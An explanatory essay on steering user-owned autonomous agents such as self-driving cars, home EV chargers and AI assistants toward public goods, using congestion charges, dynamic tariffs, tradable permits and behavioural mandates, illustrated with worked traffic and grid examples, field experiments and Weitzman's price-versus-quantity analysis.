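# Steering privately owned autonomous agents toward public goods: congestion charges, dynamic tariffs, tradable permits and behavioural mandates

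## Agents that serve their owners and resources that everyone shares

A user-owned agent is a device or program that decides and acts for the person who owns or employs it. Examples include a self-driving car that picks its own route, a home charger that chooses when to charge an electric car, and an AI assistant that searches, books and buys on its user's instructions. The owner is the person whose interests the agent serves and who can change its settings or replace it.

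Most of what these agents use belongs to somebody else. A self-driving car uses public roads, a charger draws power through a cable that supplies the whole street, and a software assistant sends requests to websites that other people also visit. An agent can therefore serve its owner well and still make things worse for everyone who shares those resources. When enough agents do this, their owners lose too, because each owner is affected by all the other agents.

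A regulator here is whoever sets a charge, tariff, cap or rule, such as a government, a grid company or a platform. It has to get a tolerable collective result from agents it does not own. Economists studied this problem with human drivers and households long before software made any of the decisions, and AI research has been slower to take it up. Ghoroghi (2026) writes in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* that work on AI in buildings mostly tries to make each agent safe by itself, an approach that cannot describe a harmful outcome that no single agent chose.

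### Who already has one

Chargers are the most ordinary of the three. Home chargers and electric cars normally let owners delay charging with a timer or an app, and few owners would think of this as an agent. Assistants are at an earlier stage. Chatbots that answer questions are in mass use, but programs that act on the answers are newer. Ghoroghi describes language-model agents as moving from conversation to action, and points to learning programs that already adjust the heating in commercial buildings.

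For cars, the numbers depend on whether a human has to watch the road. Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving software steers and brakes, but the driver must stay ready to take over. It had 1.74 million paying users at the end of September 2026, up 67% in a year, according to *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%，马斯克谈FSD入华进展* (刘, 2026). That count includes outright purchases and monthly subscriptions but not free trials.

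Companies own almost all the cars that drive without human supervision. The largest American operator is Alphabet's Waymo, which had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, citing the news site Semafor). Its service had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California, according to Hubbard's calculation from the state regulator's data (2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). A passenger hires such a car for one trip and has no say over how it behaves before or after.

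Tesla first invited private buyers to order its Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel, on 13 November 2026. The offer went to selected customers, at $29,990 plus $299 a month (Claims Journal, 2026, *Tesla Invites Select Customers to Buy Cybercab for Personal Use*). The car will drive unsupervised only where Tesla's own robotaxi service runs. Tesla scheduled the first deliveries for December (Klender, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*). Elon Musk, the chief executive, expects Tesla to keep and operate the vast majority of Cybercabs itself (Hogan, *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*). Tensor, a smaller carmaker, also planned to deliver a privately owned car in 2026 that drives itself under defined conditions and comes when its owner summons it (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Tensor показала личный автомобиль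 с автопилотом четвёртого уровня*).

Tesla has pushed back its target for unsupervised driving in customers' cars to the second quarter of 2027. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that owners would begin by placing their cars in Tesla's managed fleet. That fleet serves six American metropolitan areas, and in most of them it covers only a small part of the city.

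The Cybercab's sales agreement also raises the question of who really owns the car. Muller (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab*, found that the contracts bar buyers from reselling the car without Tesla's permission, under a penalty of at least $50,000, and usually from lending it unless they ride along. Tesla can redraw the area in which the car operates, and can disable a car remotely if its buyer breaks the resale rule. The buyer pays the bills, but the manufacturer keeps much of the control. A road toll charged to the buyer will therefore change the car's route only if the manufacturer's software takes the toll into account or lets the buyer tell it to. However, a regulator that wants to change how every such car behaves has only one company to deal with.

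### Costs that fall on other people

An external cost is a cost that an agent's action imposes on people other than its owner. Empty driving is a clear example. Waymo's cars covered 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, and Hubbard reports that 47.9% of those miles, or about 16 million, had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the quarter before. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, cars may have been moving into new territory, or there may be other causes, and the data cannot separate them. Waymo pays for the electricity, the wear and the remote staff who help stuck cars, but not for the time other drivers lose behind its empty vehicles, which take up as much road as full ones.

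Waymo's cars are not user-owned, but private owners will have the same incentive. Someone who drives downtown has to park, because keeping the car moving would mean spending their own time driving it. A self-driving car could circle the block or go home instead, and an agent that minimises its owner's costs will do so if that is cheaper than parking.

The marginal external cost is more helpful than the total external cost for deciding how much use is too much. It is the external cost of one more unit of use, such as one more car or one more kilowatt. It is close to zero on an empty road and can exceed everything the driver pays for the trip when the road is near its limit. The social optimum is the pattern of use with the lowest total cost, or the highest total benefit, counted over everyone. It usually includes some congestion, because people could get more out of a road that is never crowded.

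Shared resources differ in whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether people can be kept from using them. Clean air is a pure public good because breathing it leaves no less for others and nobody can shut a neighbour out of it. A stable grid is another, because every home on it gets the same steady supply whether or not its occupants helped keep it steady. On a road, an extra car bothers nobody at four in the morning but takes space from all the others at eight, and a barrier or camera can keep out drivers who have not paid.

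The electricity network's overall stability is a public good, while the cable under a particular street is a crowded resource with a fixed capacity. Ghoroghi warns that a controller that approves requests one at a time invites a race to ask first, because each command it approves leaves less spare capacity on the cable for the next.

People can free ride on a public good, enjoying it while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose a thousand households share a grid. Each charger that waits until midnight costs its owner a dollar's worth of convenience and saves the households five dollars in total. If all thousand wait, every household comes out four dollars ahead. But each owner's share of the five dollars their charger saves is only half a cent. Whatever the other 999 do, each owner is 99.5 cents better off if the charger starts at six in the evening, so a charger that acts in its owner's interest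 will start then.

### Two roads

The standard example of a crowded road goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Everyone in a town drives to the next town each morning by one of two roads. The first is long and wide and takes one hour however many cars use it. The second is short and narrow and takes x hours when a share x of the cars is on it, so the drive takes twelve minutes with a fifth of the traffic and an hour with all of it.

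If each car picks the quicker road for its owner, cars keep moving to the short road until all of them are on it, because x is below 1 and the short road is faster as long as any car is still on the long road. Every trip then takes an hour, as it would if the short road did not exist.

Now look for the split that minimises the average time. A share 1 − x of the cars takes one hour and a share x takes x hours, so the average is

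(1 − x) · 1 + x · x = 1 − x + x².

The average travel time has slope 2x − 1, so it is lowest at x = 1/2. Half the cars then take an hour and the other half take thirty minutes, for an average of 0.75 hours. Selfish routing takes a third longer on average. Computer scientists call the ratio of the two averages, here 4/3, the price of anarchy. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that it never exceeds 4/3 in any road network where the travel time on each road rises in a straight line with its traffic. Travel times on real roads rise more abruptly, and the ratio can then be much higher.

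The selfish cars choose badly because each considers only its own travel time and ignores the delay it causes others. The total time spent on the short road is x · x, and its slope is 2x. One x is the joining car's own travel time, and the other is the delay it adds for everyone already there, called the marginal external cost. In a town of a thousand cars, each car on the short road slows every other car there by 3.6 seconds, too little to notice. But the total delay each car causes is an hour when all thousand take the short road, and half an hour at the best split.

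A toll worth half an hour makes the owner count the missing part. (For people who value an hour at $20, that is $10.) The short road now costs x + 1/2, the long road still costs 1, and the two are equal when x is 1/2. The cars remain as selfish as before and the average falls to 0.75. Other tolls do less well:

| Toll (in hours) | Share on the short road | Average travel time (hours) | Toll paid per car, averaged over everyone (in hours) |
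|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.8125 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.8125 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A toll set at half the right level still captures three quarters of the possible gain, which is encouraging for a regulator with poor data. The bottom row is less encouraging. A regulator who measures the marginal external cost on an ordinary morning, when every car takes the short road, will get one hour. A toll of that size empties the short road completely and leaves the town no better off than it was without a toll. The right toll equals the marginal external cost at the social optimum, which nobody can observe until the toll is in place. Estimating it for real streets takes much more work than in this example.

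The last two columns add up to one hour in every row, so each driver is as badly off as before at any toll, counting time and toll together. Whoever collects the money gets the whole gain. Drivers in this town have no reason to welcome the charge unless the regulator hands the revenue back or spends it on something they want. This result depends on the drivers all being alike. In a real town, the people in the greatest hurry would gain from a clear road even after paying.

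The example also assumes that the cars settle into the even split. Suppose instead that they all run the same software, which picks today's road from yesterday's figures. Yesterday everyone took the short road, where the drive and toll together were equivalent to an hour and a half, so today everyone takes the long one. Tomorrow the software sends everyone back, because the short road was empty today and would have cost only the toll. The average journey still takes an hour every day, even though the toll is exactly right. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a program is wrong to treat the other agents as a fixed part of its surroundings unless their behaviour stays the same while it adapts.

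### Changing the rules

Setting the toll was a small example of mechanism design, which means choosing rules so that self-interested choices produce the result the designer wants. Ghoroghi calls it "game theory run in reverse". Game theory normally predicts what people will do under given rules, whereas the designer starts with an outcome and looks for rules that lead to it. According to the history of the field in Novikov's *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), the economist Leonid Hurwicz posed the problem in papers of 1972 and 1973 and shared the 2007 Nobel prize for it. Soviet control theorists had been building much the same theory since 1969. Under many sets of rules, agents can settle on more than one outcome. These theorists normally judged the rules by the best outcome, assuming that an agent who is indifferent between choices does what the rule-maker prefers. When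 they could not assume this, they judged the rules by the worst outcome. Much of the field deals with owners who know things the regulator does not and may lie about them, a difficulty that the example of the two roads avoids.

A regulator can act at three points: what the owner pays, what the agent does, and what the agent aims at.

Three of the four main instruments change what the owner pays. A congestion charge is a payment for using a crowded resource, such as the toll on the short road, and ideally equals the marginal external cost. A dynamic tariff is a price that varies over time, either on a fixed timetable or with current conditions, so a charger can save its owner money by waiting. A tradable permit is a right to a limited amount of use. The regulator issues permits up to a fixed total, and owners can then buy and sell them. If the town issued permits for half its cars, each permit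 would sell for about the value of half an hour, and traffic would divide as it does under the toll.

The fourth instrument, the behavioural mandate, is a legal rule on how the agent must act or how its maker must configure it. For example, the town might bar half of all number plates from the short road each day. Ghoroghi distinguishes penalising a forbidden act from making it impossible, and with machines a regulator can sometimes do the latter. In a building, this can be as simple as a control system that blocks the command.

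An objective mandate is a legal rule that sets the goal an agent must pursue. The town could require every car to minimise the total travel time of all drivers. Each car would then count the short road as taking 2x hours, its own travel time plus the delay it causes others, and compare that with one hour. Cars would stop joining the short road at x = 1/2.

In theory, then, every one of these methods can bring the town's average trip to 45 minutes, but they give owners different incentives. Under the number-plate rule or the objective mandate, an owner whose car takes the long road spends an hour on a trip that takes a neighbour thirty minutes, and could save half an hour by getting round the rule or changing the software. Under the toll or the permit, the same owner would gain nothing by switching roads, because the price of the toll or permit would offset the time saved.

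## Measuring the cost each agent puts on others

The right toll in the two-road town was easy to work out because everyone knew how the delay on the short road rose with traffic. On real streets, someone has to estimate how delay rises with traffic first. Caps and rules depend on this estimate as much as tolls do, because without it a regulator cannot tell how much traffic is too much.

### The delay curve

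Traffic engineers usually start from a formula that the US Bureau of Public Roads published in 1964:

t = t₀ (1 + 0.15 (q/K)⁴)

Here t is the travel time, t₀ the travel time on an empty road, q the traffic in cars per hour, and K the road's capacity. If a trip takes 20 minutes on an empty road, it takes 23 minutes when traffic is at capacity (q/K = 1), so each driver loses 3 minutes to congestion.

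The total delay one more car causes the others is the slope of the curve multiplied by the number of cars already there, or 0.6 · t₀ · (q/K)⁴. At capacity this is 12 minutes, or $6 with time valued at $30 an hour. At half capacity, the fourth power makes the delay sixteen times smaller, so the extra car delays the others by a total of 45 seconds, worth about 38 cents.

The delay a driver causes others is four times the delay the driver suffers, because the exponent is four. If delay rose in a straight line with traffic, as it did in the two-road town, the delay caused would equal the delay suffered. The last column below shows a straight-line case that also gives a 3-minute delay at capacity.

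| Traffic as a share of capacity | Driver's own delay (minutes) | Delay caused to others (minutes) | Cost to others at $30 an hour | Delay caused to others if the curve were straight (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.75 | $0.38 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.9 | $2.46 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 7.9 | $3.94 | 2.7 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 12.0 | $6.00 | 3.0 |
| 1.2 | 6.2 | 24.9 | $12.44 | 3.6 |

How much a charge can gain depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose a charge persuades a driver who hardly minds when to travel to leave an hour later, when traffic is at 90% of capacity instead of 100%. The gain to society is roughly the difference between the delays the car causes in the two hours. On the steep curve that is 12 minus 7.9, or about 4 minutes. On the straight one it is 18 seconds. The two roads are equally slow at the busiest hour, so a regulator who knows only how bad the rush hour is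 can't tell whether a charge is worthwhile.

In a heavy traffic jam, fewer cars pass any given point in an hour, so a roadside counter reads low just when the delay is worst. Measuring density, the number of vehicles on a stretch of road at one time, avoids this problem.

### A field experiment in Bangalore

Kreindler (2023), in *Peak-Hour Road Congestion Pricing*, measured both the delay curve and drivers' willingness to change their plans in Bangalore, by one ranking the most congested city in India. A smartphone app that tracked location recorded 117,527 trips by 1,747 volunteers over 185 days, enough to estimate how the number of vehicles on the road varied through the day. Google Maps supplied the delay on 30 routes every 20 minutes. Because speed also affects how many people choose to drive, Kreindler used the regular daily swings in demand to isolate the effect of traffic on speed.

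The delay curve was almost perfectly straight, with no upward bend at rush hour, and it was also straight on individual main roads. An extra 7-kilometre trip adds 1.3 minutes to other people's driving if it starts at seven in the morning and 14.6 minutes if it starts at nine, when the trip itself takes 26 minutes.

Kreindler's experiment, which used two kinds of charge, enrolled 497 people who commuted by car, motorcycle or scooter, most of them recruited at petrol stations. The charges came out of each participant's prepaid account, and participants kept whatever was left.

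The first charge varied with departure time. Its rate rose for an hour, stayed at its peak for an hour and fell for an hour, in both the morning and the evening. The peak rate was 12 rupees per kilometre for some drivers and 24 for others, and the charges lasted three weeks. One comparison group paid nothing, and another received only information about its trips and how to shorten them. The second charge applied for one week to drivers who crossed a small circular area on their usual route. It started at 80 or 160 rupees, and drivers could avoid it by taking a detour that added 3 to 14 minutes. Only 254 of the participants had a route that suited this design.

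Drivers responded to both charges, though not dramatically. Before the morning peak, they left three or four minutes earlier on average. The group on the higher rate shifted its travel enough to cut its exposure to the charge by 13%, but neither the lower rate nor information alone had a clear effect. The route charge had a larger effect, raising the share of commuting trips that took the detour from about 12% to 40%. The share stayed near 20% after the charge ended, which suggests that people had kept to their old route out of habit.

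Kreindler estimated from these choices that commuters would pay 609 rupees to avoid an hour of driving, more than three times their average wage. They also disliked shifting their schedules to escape traffic, and would pay an estimated 552 rupees to avoid arriving an hour early and 344 to avoid arriving an hour late.

Kreindler then simulated the best possible set of charges for the whole city. The average trip shortened from 37.4 to 34.9 minutes, but inconvenient departure times offset about two thirds of the benefit. The net gain was 9.4 rupees per commuter, or 2.3% of the total cost of the trip, with a plausible range from 0.7% to 4.5%. People who travelled at the peak were worse off even after receiving an equal share of the revenue.

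The gain is small mostly because the curve relating travel time to traffic is straight. When Kreindler gave traffic an exponent of 1.5, which bends the curve upward, the gain rose to about 11%. An exponent of 0.5 cut it to almost nothing. Making drivers four times less averse to arriving early raised the gain only to 3.7%. Software agents should respond to prices more readily than people do. About half of the drivers who faced charges could not remember the details, which a navigation program would store. But on roads like Bangalore's, responding better to the price would add little to the gain.

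The experiment could not measure how many trips a charge would prevent, because it charged people even on days when they made no trips, to stop them from leaving their phones at home. Kreindler simulated this effect instead, and the gain passed 4% only if a flat 100-rupee fee would have removed more than a quarter of the traffic. The calculation left out pollution, delays to bus passengers, and long-run choices such as where to live. The gain also depends on how congested the city is, and would rise to 4.2% if the peak delay were 4.5 minutes per kilometre instead of 4.

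The straight line does not hold everywhere. Researchers found a similar relationship in Bogotá, but Kreindler notes that the slope measured from taxi trips in Yokohama is several times steeper. New York's curve is also steeper than Bangalore's. On Beijing's highways, an extra car costs other people about 1.6 times what it costs its own driver, compared with 0.66 times in Rome. A regulator who uses another city's curve, or the 1964 formula, to judge whether a charge is worthwhile could be relying on an estimate that is wrong by a factor of several.

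### When nobody has to drive

All these estimates assume a driver who dislikes spending time at the wheel, but people in a self-driving car can read, work or sleep. *Autonomous cars and activity-based bottleneck model* (Yu, van den Berg and Verhoef, 2022) cites a survey experiment in which people valued saving an hour of travel 31% less in a self-driving car than in an ordinary one. Another survey found a reduction for people who would work on the way, but none for those who would relax. Both surveys asked about cars the respondents had never used, so the size of the effect is a guess.

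Take 31% anyway, and go back to the 20-minute road at capacity. The trip costs an ordinary driver $11.50 in time. It costs the passenger of a self-driving car about $7.90, and an empty car costs its owner no time at all. Each of the three still imposes 12 minutes on other people. The owner's reason to stay off a busy road weakens, while the harm to others stays at $6 for as long as those others are driving themselves. (Once they all ride in self-driving cars too, it falls to about $4.10.)

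Self-driving cars may also change when people travel. A passenger who can sleep in the car loses less by leaving home early, and one who can work loses less by arriving late. In a model Yu and colleagues built on this idea, a commuter who switches to a self-driving car can ease or worsen congestion for other commuters. Nobody has tested this result on a road.

It is easier to test how much more people would drive, because a human chauffeur can stand in for the software. For *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles*, Harb, Xiao and colleagues (2018) gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a free chauffeur for their own cars for 60 hours in one week. Participants could send the car on errands without them, as they could with a self-driving car. Miles driven were 83% higher than in the weeks before and after. They more than tripled for one retired woman who had told the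 researchers that she hardly left her neighbourhood.

In *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022) describe a later, larger trial in Sacramento that provided chauffeurs to 43 households, 34 of them for one week and nine for two. Miles driven rose 60%. Trips with only the chauffeur aboard made up 47.5% of the added miles, and on most of these the chauffeur was returning home after dropping someone off or going to collect someone. Public transport trips fell 71%. Some commuters who had taken the train or bus downtown, where parking is scarce and expensive, now rode in by car and sent it back.

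The increase varied widely between households. Retired households drove 121% more and families with children only 18% more, perhaps because the families' days were already full. One household, an elderly person living with someone who could not drive because of a disability, increased its mileage by 700%. The extra miles greatly improved those two people's lives, and a regulator who treats all induced driving as waste would miss that benefit.

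The 60% increase may be too low, because participants had to book their hours in advance, half of them said a stranger in the car made them or their passengers uncomfortable, and 70% said they would have used a real self-driving car more. It may also be too high, because the service was a novelty, a third of participants admitted moving activities into the chauffeur week, and two thirds were already impatient for self-driving cars. Excluding trips longer than 25 miles, the increase was 47%. The biggest limitation, unavoidable in a trial of 43 households, is that their extra driving did not slow Sacramento's traffic. If everyone drove 60% more, the roads would fill up and some of those trips would no longer be worth making.

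Even a much smaller change would make an existing estimate of the external cost wrong. Suppose one car in six became self-driving and each drove 60% more, on the same roads at the same hours. Traffic would rise by 10%. On the fourth-power curve, the delay each extra car causes on a road that had been at full capacity would rise from 12 minutes to 17.6, and the matching charge from $6 to about $8.80.

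### Agents that move together

Human drivers spread out partly because some forget the toll, some stick to an old route and some oversleep. Software that checks prices and traffic every minute reacts sooner, and many copies of it will react in the same way. On a steep delay curve, this greatly increases the average delay. If traffic on the 20-minute road stays at capacity every day, the average delay is 3 minutes. If the cars switch roads together, as they did in the two-road town, and traffic swings between half and one and a half times capacity, the same total traffic produces an average delay of 11.4 minutes per driver. On the straight curve, it would be 3.75 minutes. Chargers that all wait for the same cheap hour harm a grid in a similar way by creating a shadow peak. An estimate that adds one car to otherwise unchanged traffic does not capture this harm, so a regulator also needs to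 know how many agents will move at once.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied when this becomes dangerous. Seven agents repeatedly chose whether to try for a resource with room for between one and six of them. Six small language models, one of them used twice, supplied the forecasts. Each had between 124 and 410 million parameters, and Johnson chose them because they resemble software that runs on a device without an internet connection.

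In each round, the model received the recent demand figures as a string of digits and assigned probabilities to possible values of the next figure. Separate code added up the probabilities of the values within capacity. A number representing the agent's disposition then made the agent more likely to follow that forecast or to do the opposite. A weighted random draw determined the choice. An agent scored a point for going when there was room or staying away when there was not, and lost a point otherwise.

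Johnson compared five populations. In the simplest, each agent tossed an independent coin, weighted so that average demand equalled capacity. The others added learning from past scores, a mixture of different models, or a tendency to form groups with similar agents. "Intelligence" in the title refers to these additions, and the experiment did not test the effect of replacing a small model with a large one.

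The outcome depended on the ratio of capacity to population. Below about one half, the coin-tossers overloaded the resource least often, and identical models that learned did worst. Above about 0.6, mixed models that learned almost never overloaded it. The crossover appeared again with 11 and 15 agents.

Agents that learn tend to form blocs that act together. With grouping switched on, the seven agents typically split into two opposed blocs of three, with one agent on its own. When a bloc of three moves to use the resource, it exceeds a capacity of two but fits within a capacity of four. In Johnson's example, a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give all the cars the same cheap software, while a city with five stations should pay for varied software that learns.

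That advice is stronger than the experiment can bear. The coin-tossers had the right odds built in, which takes knowledge of both the capacity and the number of agents. The other agents knew neither, so some of the coin-tossers' advantage is information and has little to do with simplicity. Even they would overload two stations in about a third of rounds. Johnson also wrote the grouping behaviour into the code instead of watching it emerge. And when the resource had room for only one, some agents "won" 84% of rounds while the system overloaded in 91.5%, which is possible because staying away from a crowd counts as winning. The owner of a car with a flat battery would not count it that way. (Johnson co-founded a firm that advises on AI deployment, but reports that the work was not done for it.)

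A companion experiment, reported in Mori and Johnson's *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), did use large models. It put three or four agents in a similar game and told them the capacity and the number of players. Larger models, including GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, against 53.8% for smaller ones, but other conditions also differed between the runs, so model size may not explain the gap. If each agent had decided by flipping a correctly weighted coin, the system would have been overloaded in 26% to 31% of rounds in the two set-ups for which the paper gives figures. Not all of the excess over this benchmark comes from agents thinking alike, because the benchmark assumes that agents hold back for everyone's sake, which user-owned agents have no reason to do. With three players and one place, purely self-interested agents that randomise independently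 would each go half the time under these payoffs and would overload the system in half of the rounds.

*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) provides better evidence on copies. It varied how many of eleven agents ran the stronger of two models. Each round, every agent picked one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side won. Suppose the weaker agents pick one side with probability 1/2 + ε, and the stronger ones spot this and pick the other side with probability q. If the stronger agents make up a share f of the population, the two sides are equally crowded on average when 2ε(1 − f) = (2q − 1)f. Above that share, if the stronger agents keep to the same rule, the side they favour is more crowded on average and they tend to lose.

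The pilot roughly matched this prediction. A single copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro had a small, noisy advantage over agents running the cheaper Flash-Lite. Two or three copies had no advantage, and six did worse than the Flash-Lite agents. The advantage vanished at a share of about 0.13, close to the predicted 0.14, though with so few agents the prediction could have been anywhere from 0.07 to 0.25. Chong and colleagues also tried to stop the agents from making the same choices by giving each one a private random number to use as it liked. Few of the agents' choices followed the number, and the advantage did not return.

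## Choosing between a price, a cap and a rule

A regulator that has estimated the harm must still choose whether to put a price on each unit of use, cap the total, or write a rule about what devices may do. If it knew everything, it could get the same result from any of them, as in the two-road town. In practice, the choice depends on whether the regulator knows how much each owner would lose through restraint, which here means using less of a shared resource, or using it at another time or place. It also depends on whether the harm rises smoothly or jumps at a limit, and on whether the regulator can meter use and check that a device complies.

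### What restraint costs each owner

Suppose two neighbours with electric cars must together move 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of charging out of the early evening. One works from home and rarely drives before noon. The other is a nurse who often gets called out at night. For both, each kilowatt-hour shifted is more inconvenient than the last. After q kilowatt-hours, the next one costs the homeworker 0.1q dollars and the nurse 0.4q dollars, so their total costs are 0.05q² and 0.2q² dollars.

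A rule that treats the neighbours alike makes each shift 5 kWh. That costs the homeworker $1.25 and the nurse $5.00, or $6.25 together. The rule is wasteful because the nurse's last kilowatt-hour costs $2.00, while the homeworker could shift another for about 50 cents.

If the grid company instead adds 80 cents to the price of every kilowatt-hour used in the early evening, each charger shifts its use to other hours until shifting one more kilowatt-hour would cost its owner 80 cents. The homeworker's charger shifts 8 kilowatt-hours and the nurse's shifts 2. The total is still 10, but the cost of shifting falls to $4.00, made up of $3.20 for the homeworker and $0.80 for the nurse. The company does not need to know either owner's costs or which owner is the nurse.

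The company did need to find the 80-cent price. At 60 cents the neighbours would have shifted only 7.5 kWh, and the company would have had to notice the shortfall and try again. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974), the standard comparison of the two instruments, argues that naming the right price is in principle no easier than naming the right quantity. A price divides whatever total it produces at the lowest cost, but Weitzman thought this was of secondary interest if the total was wrong. Suppose an emergency rescue needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering airlines to supply them is inefficient, because some airlines can spare a plane more easily than others. But offering a price might bring too few planes for the rescue to succeed.

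The saving also depends on how much owners differ. If the next kilowatt-hour cost each neighbour 0.16q dollars, an equal split would cost $4.00 and a price could not improve on it. (Where owners do differ, a cap whose shares they can trade does as well as a price.)

A low cost in dollars does not always mean a low need. The homeworker might shift 8 kWh because waiting is easy, or because 80 cents matters more to someone with little money. In *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective*, Weitzman (1974) found that prices are better than rationing at getting a scarce good to those who need it most when needs vary widely and incomes are fairly equal, and that rationing is better when needs are similar and incomes are very unequal.

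### Smooth harm and hard limits

A regulator usually has to commit to a price or a cap before it learns what restraint will cost. If restraint costs more than expected, a price lets owners do less of it, while a cap holds the amount fixed and makes them bear the extra cost. Neither result is exactly right, and Weitzman worked out which one comes closer.

Let c be the slope of the marginal cost of restraint, meaning how fast each further unit gets harder. Let b be how steeply the marginal benefit falls as restraint increases. Let σ² be the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost. The expected advantage of a price over a cap is then

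σ²(c − b) / (2c²)

The price is better if b is smaller than c, and the cap is better if b is larger. The regulator's uncertainty about the benefit does not affect this choice, because it causes the same loss under both instruments.

Suppose c = 1 and σ² = 4, so that the marginal cost is typically 2 above or below what the regulator expected. If it is 2 above, owners facing the price reduce their restraint by 2/c, or 2 units, which brings their marginal cost back down to the price. Owners under the cap cannot reduce their restraint. The best reduction would be 2/(b + c), and missing it by m units causes a loss of (b + c)m²/2.

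| | b = 0.25 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut in restraint | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Cut under the price | 2 | 2 |
| Cut under the cap | 0 | 0 |
| Loss under the price | 0.1 | 6.4 |
| Loss under the cap | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Advantage of the price | +1.5 | −6 |

On most roads delay builds gradually, which keeps b low. If a toll is slightly too weak, a few extra cars slow everyone down a little. How low b is depends on the delay curve. Bangalore's is close to a straight line, so a wrong toll does less damage there than on a busy road that follows the 1964 formula, where the delay caused by one more car grows much faster.

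A transformer is different. Suppose the one that serves a street has 50 kilowatts to spare in the evening and each charger draws 7. Seven cars can charge at once without bothering anyone, but an eighth overloads the transformer and may leave the whole street dark. The benefit of restraint is close to zero below the limit and enormous above it, so b is very large there. A price that leaves seven cars charging on an average evening will leave ten on some evenings, and the transformer has to survive those too. A cap is the better choice. (Real transformers can run above their rating for a while, at the cost of a shorter life, so the limit is less sharp than in this example.)

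Chargers also tend to have a low c. A car that must be full by 7 a.m. can charge at midnight or at 3 a.m. without its owner noticing the difference. When the cost of shifting is nearly zero and hardly rises, a price difference of one cent can move every car on the street. Weitzman warned that the smallest miscalculation then produces far too much restraint or far too little. If owners have almost no room left to shift, however, c is very large, and a price and a cap give nearly the same result.

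The disadvantage of a price grows without limit as b rises or as c shrinks, but a price has a very large advantage only when both slopes are close to zero and b is smaller than c. Weitzman concluded that planners who do not know the slopes well will often prefer a quantity, to avoid the worst mistakes.

### Where the formula can mislead

The formula treats marginal cost and marginal benefit as straight lines near the target. It also assumes that if costs differ from what was expected, the marginal cost line shifts up or down but keeps its slope. The benefit curve has a corner at a transformer's limit, so the formula can show which instrument to favour there but not by how much.

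The formula also assumes that surprises about cost are unrelated to surprises about benefit, but on a road they often go together. Heavy rain makes people more reluctant to leave the car at home, and it also slows traffic, so each car does more harm. Under a fixed toll, more people then drive just when keeping cars off the road is worth most. Weitzman's correction subtracts the covariance of the two surprises, divided by c, from the price's advantage. In the example with b = 0.25, if the surprise about benefit is always half the surprise about cost, the covariance is 2 and the price's advantage of 1.5 becomes a disadvantage of 0.5.

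Another assumption is that the regulator knows how strongly owners will respond to a price. If b is 0.8 in the same example, the price has an advantage of 0.4. That advantage disappears if the standard deviation of the response is half its average size. Few private self-driving cars are on the road yet, so a city that wants to toll them would have to guess how their owners will respond.

The comparison also applies only until the regulator next changes the price or the cap. If the regulator could adjust either one continuously and owners responded at once, it would not matter which one it used. Software that reads a new price every five minutes brings that situation closer, but agents that all react quickly to the latest price can swing back and forth together, as the cars in the two-road town did.

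So far the formula has treated all owners as one. Having many of them usually helps the price, because their surprises partly cancel out and because those who find restraint easy do more of it. For n similar owners with fixed individual quotas as the alternative, Weitzman's result amounts to replacing b with

b(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where ρ is the correlation between the surprises in different owners' costs, and the slopes b and c describe the whole group. Take b = 4 again, where the cap won by 6, and suppose there are 100 owners. If their surprises are independent, the price now wins by 1.92. If the surprises are identical, the cap wins by 6 as before. The answer changes at a correlation of about 0.24.

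Shared software can make car owners' charging needs more correlated. If an update requires every car to have a full battery by six in the morning, waiting to charge becomes more inconvenient for all the owners on the same night, and all hundred cars respond in the same way. The case for a price is therefore weaker when one manufacturer's program runs all the cars on a street than when a hundred people decide separately.

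A regulator can use different instruments for different resources. Weitzman's example was a fishery with a quota for the lake and a price for the pond, and a city could likewise cap the load on its transformers and charge for its roads. Neighbouring cities can also choose separately. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) found that when pollution crosses borders, comparing the two slopes still gives each jurisdiction its best choice, provided their uncertainties are independent.

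A cap with tradable shares fixes the total and divides it among owners at low cost, but the division works only if a unit saved in one place is as good as a unit saved in another. For example, a kilowatt saved on one street doesn't relieve an overloaded transformer on the next. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed shares can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes.

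### Metering use and checking compliance

A price or a quota is only possible if someone can measure how much each owner uses, and often when and where. A rule may only require checking whether the owner has complied. Weitzman gave the example of open-pit mines that pollute nearby water. Nobody can measure how much pollutant seeps into the ground, but an inspector can easily see whether a mine has installed the required equipment.

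| Instrument | What the regulator has to observe | What it cannot be sure of in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Each owner's use | Total use |
| Cap, divided into quotas | Each owner's use | What restraint will cost |
| Rule about the device | Whether the device complies | Total use, and what restraint will cost |

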